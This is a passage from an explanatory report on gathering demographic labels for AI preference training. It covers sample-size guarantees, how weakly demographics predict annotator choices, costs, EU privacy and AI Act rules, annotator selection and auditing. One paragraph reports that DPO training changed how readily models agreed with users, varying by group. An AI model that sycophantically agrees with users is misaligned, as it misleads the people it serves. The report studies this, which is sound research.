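where $m$ is the number of responses, $K$ is the number of groups, $T$ is the number of people who each make one comparison, and $p_k$ is the group's share of the population. This version assumes that the method chooses which responses to compare. If it compares random pairs, $m(m-1)/2$ replaces $m-1$.

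The product $Tp_k$ is the expected number of group members in a random sample. A group with 1% of the population therefore needs a sample 20 times as large as a group with 20% for the same guarantee. Using the theorem's constants, with two groups and three responses to one prompt, the company would need about 540,000 students to ensure at 95% confidence that no alternative beats the policy by more than 55% to 45% among a 20% minority. For a 1% minority, it would need about 11 million. Adding groups increases the required sample far less. Naming a thousand overlapping groups instead of two would multiply the 540,000 by about two and a half, provided none was smaller than 20%.

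Bounds like these are usually pessimistic, and a test on real ratings of four coffees gave better results. Brodkey and colleagues used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF, so that group got roughly 93% of the utility of its best fixed choice with GLHF and 78% with NLHF. The researchers also ran an exploratory study on six answers to one question, but those ratings came from a language model.

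GLHF gives different people different answers, so the company needs the labels both during training and when the assistant is in use. If the company doesn't know a new student's income, it gets no benefit from the low-income group's guarantee. Brodkey and colleagues point out that chatbots with user accounts already have settings, custom instructions and stored memories that could reveal group membership.

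The value of the labels also depends on whether they are related to people's preferences. If they are not, no method can improve on the worst-case limit for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, the group's distortion approaches 1, the best possible value.

### Demographics as a guide to preferences

Demographic labels can predict individuals' preferences poorly even when the groups differ widely on average. Suppose 60% of low-income students and 40% of well-off students prefer grant information, and the two groups are the same size. Most surveys would easily detect this 20-point gap. But income would explain only 4% of the variance in students' choices, because each group is divided almost evenly.

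Much of the evidence comes from people who labelled offensive text. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, finds that gender, race, age and politics affect judgments on socially charged tasks such as rating toxicity, but don't consistently explain differences on more neutral tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. It also warns against inferring what an individual thinks from a group's average, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) concludes that demographics explain only part of the disagreement and that other factors are often more likely sources.

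*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that, in a task of deciding whether tweets are sexist, differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in the labels. That left 8% for demographics and everything else. The 92% includes the difference between blatantly sexist tweets and harmless ones, which almost everybody labels differently. Demographics could account for a large or small share of the remaining 8%, so these figures don't show that demographics matter little to disagreement.

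The same study found that ethnicity and region mattered, but it found no significant effect of gender or age. The odds that an annotator from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those for a comparison group. If the comparison group were evenly split on a tweet, an annotator from Africa would have about a 6% chance of calling it sexist. A developer who had recorded only gender and age would have missed this difference.

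*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) reports a preliminary analysis in which agreement across all raters was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet many demographic groups agreed closely among themselves and differed significantly from the majority. An analyst who divides raters in enough ways will find some small groups that agree by luck. *GRASP* (2023) offers a framework for testing whether such group patterns are statistically significant. A simple check is to shuffle the group labels among raters many times and see how often the shuffled groups agree as closely as the real ones.

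Chatbot data are harder to interpret. In PRISM, people chose their own topics, so a difference between older and younger participants' ratings may only reflect what they asked about. DICES, a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings, avoids this problem. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which more than 100 people rated each conversation, enough to compare groups on the same conversation. But safety ratings may divide people differently from ordinary choices between two helpful answers.

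Political views seem more informative than gender, at least on opinion questions. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, compared groups' most common answers to 1,065 questions from Pew surveys. These answers differed between Democrats and Republicans on 939 questions (88%), but between men and women on only 450 (42%). Even a slight difference can change which answer is most common, so these figures overstate how far apart the groups are. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that the Community data include political stance, which makes them useful for checking whether politics also predicts choices between chatbot responses.

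Zhao and colleagues then trained four small models to answer as 13 demographic groups do, using the same amount of data for each group within a category such as income. They checked how often a model picked its own group's most common answer on held-out questions where groups disagreed.

| Method | Own group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group named in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
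| DPO on the group's answers | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Naming the group made little difference, while data from its members made a moderate difference. Training with DPO improved every group's match but widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups in all five categories, clearly so for politics, gender and marital status. Democrats, for example, started ahead of Republicans and gained more. Equal amounts of labelled data therefore don't guarantee that a model will serve groups equally well. The training also changed how readily the models agreed with users on unrelated questions, and this effect varied by group.

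Developers can ask about values instead. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensive language across cultures, groups annotators by region and by similarity of moral values, then compares agreement within and between the groups. Values seem closer than age or region to what people want from a chatbot, but the answers aren't always informative. *PRISM-X* (2026) reproduces the record of one PRISM participant, a retired man aged 55 to 64 with vocational training. His own statement is about the importance of teamwork, which gives a developer little idea of which chatbot response he would choose.

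Recorded demographics can also be wrong. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) used a dataset that recorded demographics with every annotation, and some people had given conflicting answers, such as two age groups. A few may have moved into a new age group between annotations, but the researchers couldn't separate real changes from errors. Errors distort small groups the most. If 20% of the company's students have low incomes and one student in ten reports the wrong bracket, 31% of the students labelled low-income are well off.

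### Price and recruitment

Unlike judgments, a questionnaire costs money only once per person. If a short survey costs $2, it adds about three cents to each comparison at Community Alignment's median of 67 comparisons per person, and about eleven cents at PRISM's median of 19. For a website visitor who votes once, it adds the full $2, and many visitors would leave instead of answering. Labels are therefore cheapest per comparison in datasets that already link many choices to each person.

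Paying every group to judge every pair is too expensive for the largest datasets, so a developer could afford group labels only on a carefully chosen part of one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Human annotators verified a small core, and language models did most of the remaining curation. At a hypothetical $1 per judgment, one human judgment per pair would cost $40 million, and one from each of ten groups would cost $400 million.

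Small groups are also expensive because their members are hard to find. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a recruiter who can't target its members has to screen about 100 people to find each one. If three unrelated traits each occur in 10% of people, only one person in a thousand has all three. Amin and colleagues note that recruiting members of every target group is slow and costly, and sometimes impossible for small or intersecting groups.

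One proposal is to ask a language model to estimate how a group would judge an item. The main test used 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 members of the group in question. For women, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. Matching so few ratings is a modest result, because the average of four yes-or-no ratings has a standard error of 25 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. More human ratings would steadily reduce that error, but asking the same model again would help much less because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

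The estimate also covers only the group's average opinion, so it can't show whether the group is divided. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on rare and highly specific groups, for which training data are sparse or stereotyped. These groups are also the hardest to recruit. Amin and colleagues also acknowledge that people are still essential where a decision is legitimate only if those affected took part in it.

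### Privacy law

In the European Union, some group labels fall under a special prohibition. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), headed *Processing of special categories of personal data*, forbids organisations to process data that reveal any of the following:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership

Article 9 of the GDPR also covers genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists the exceptions, including explicit consent, substantial public interest, and research and statistics.

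Ethnicity and politics are on the list, but income, age and gender aren't, so the admissions company could record those three under the ordinary rules for personal data. A survey about traditional and secular values might also fall under the prohibition, because it could reveal religious beliefs. So might groups that an algorithm infers from choices, if membership reveals someone's religion or politics. For paid annotators, explicit consent is the obvious option.

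The EU's AI Act offers another route, for correcting bias, which was originally open only to providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which extends the route to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, says the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

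Under Article 4a, a chatbot developer may process special categories of data only when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. The biases must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The developer must also meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
2. The developer limits re-use of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonyms.
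3. Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
6. The developer's records explain why the processing was necessary.

This allowance is narrower than most methods in this section require. The company could use it to check whether the assistant gives students of one ethnicity worse advice about aid. It could less easily argue that learning each group's taste in essay advice prevents discrimination. The fourth condition rules out publishing a labelled dataset like PRISM on this basis, and the fifth rules out keeping the labels indefinitely to personalise answers. The first condition may favour methods that infer groups from choices, since a developer who can find and fix the bias that way does not need the sensitive data.

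The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended limiting such processing to what is strictly necessary and clearly defining its scope. The final text permits developers to use these data to look for bias but doesn't require them to.

### Choosing whose preferences to collect

When a developer can afford only some human judgments, it matters whose they are. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to predict each person's choices from their profile. The developer then replaces a limited number of predictions with real answers, using the paper's method, WAPA, to choose which ones.

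It estimates how wrong each prediction is by comparing it with the predictions of other models. If the first model gives a probability $\hat p$ that a person prefers one response, and the others give an average of $\hat\mu$, the expected squared error is

$$s = \hat\mu\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\,\hat p^{\,2}.$$

If the first model predicts an 80% chance that a student prefers essay advice, and the others also average 80%, the score is 0.16. If the others average 30%, it rises to 0.46, so asking this student is more useful.

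The method then multiplies the score by two weights. One is fixed and lets the developer favour a group. The other depends on how well the current labels represent the person, measured from 0 to 1. With the main experiment's settings, a question to someone at 0.7 counts two and a half times as much as the same question to someone at 0.9. The method repeatedly picks the question with the highest weighted score and updates that person's position.

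Ding and colleagues tested this on profiles of people from different parts of the world. When 20% of the comparisons had true labels and the rest had model-written ones, the trained policies closed 75 to 86% of the gap in predicting preferences between training on only model-written labels and training on only true ones. The method gave priority to people whom the labels represented badly and to a target group, a random 10% of the profiles.

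These results come from synthetic preferences rather than real annotators. The method also chose from existing answers, so it wasn't tested with people who are hard to reach or decline to reply. A deeper problem is that it looks for errors where models disagree. Suppose every model gives a low-income student a 95% chance of preferring essay advice, but the student always wants grant information. The estimated error is about 0.05 and the real one is 0.90, so the method would probably never select that student for a query. Reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen people would help catch mistakes that all the models share.

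### Labels for auditing

The best reason to record demographics may be to check how a model treats people, rather than to train it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that demographic labels are most defensible for defining and auditing a population, and less defensible as a statement of what a group's members believe. Patterns inferred from people's choices can capture differences that demographics miss.

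Wu and Bodhwani suggest several checks before treating an inferred group as real. The group should reappear when the analyst resamples the data, predict answers to new questions, and add information that simple labels or a few earlier answers don't provide. People should also confirm any description of the group's values.

The admissions company could infer groups from linked choices in its main dataset without collecting incomes. It could then ask a smaller sample of students about their income and compare how satisfied low-income and well-off students are with the assistant. It could also check whether the inferred groups differ within each income bracket.

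An audit needs far fewer people than training does. About 400 independent judgments from a group are enough to estimate its win rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The company would need 800 to compare two income brackets, and 8,000 if it wanted separate results for all 20 combinations of two income brackets, two genders and five regions. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the number of people in each combination, and they suggest statistical methods that use data from larger groups to help estimate results for small ones. These methods make the estimates more stable, but they also move an unusual group's estimate towards the average, so the company should state how much the estimates rely on data from other groups.

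Suppose the audit shows that low-income students fare badly and that most of them belong to one inferred group. The company could give that group more weight in training and then delete the income data. It would have to repeat the audit with new volunteers to check whether the change worked.
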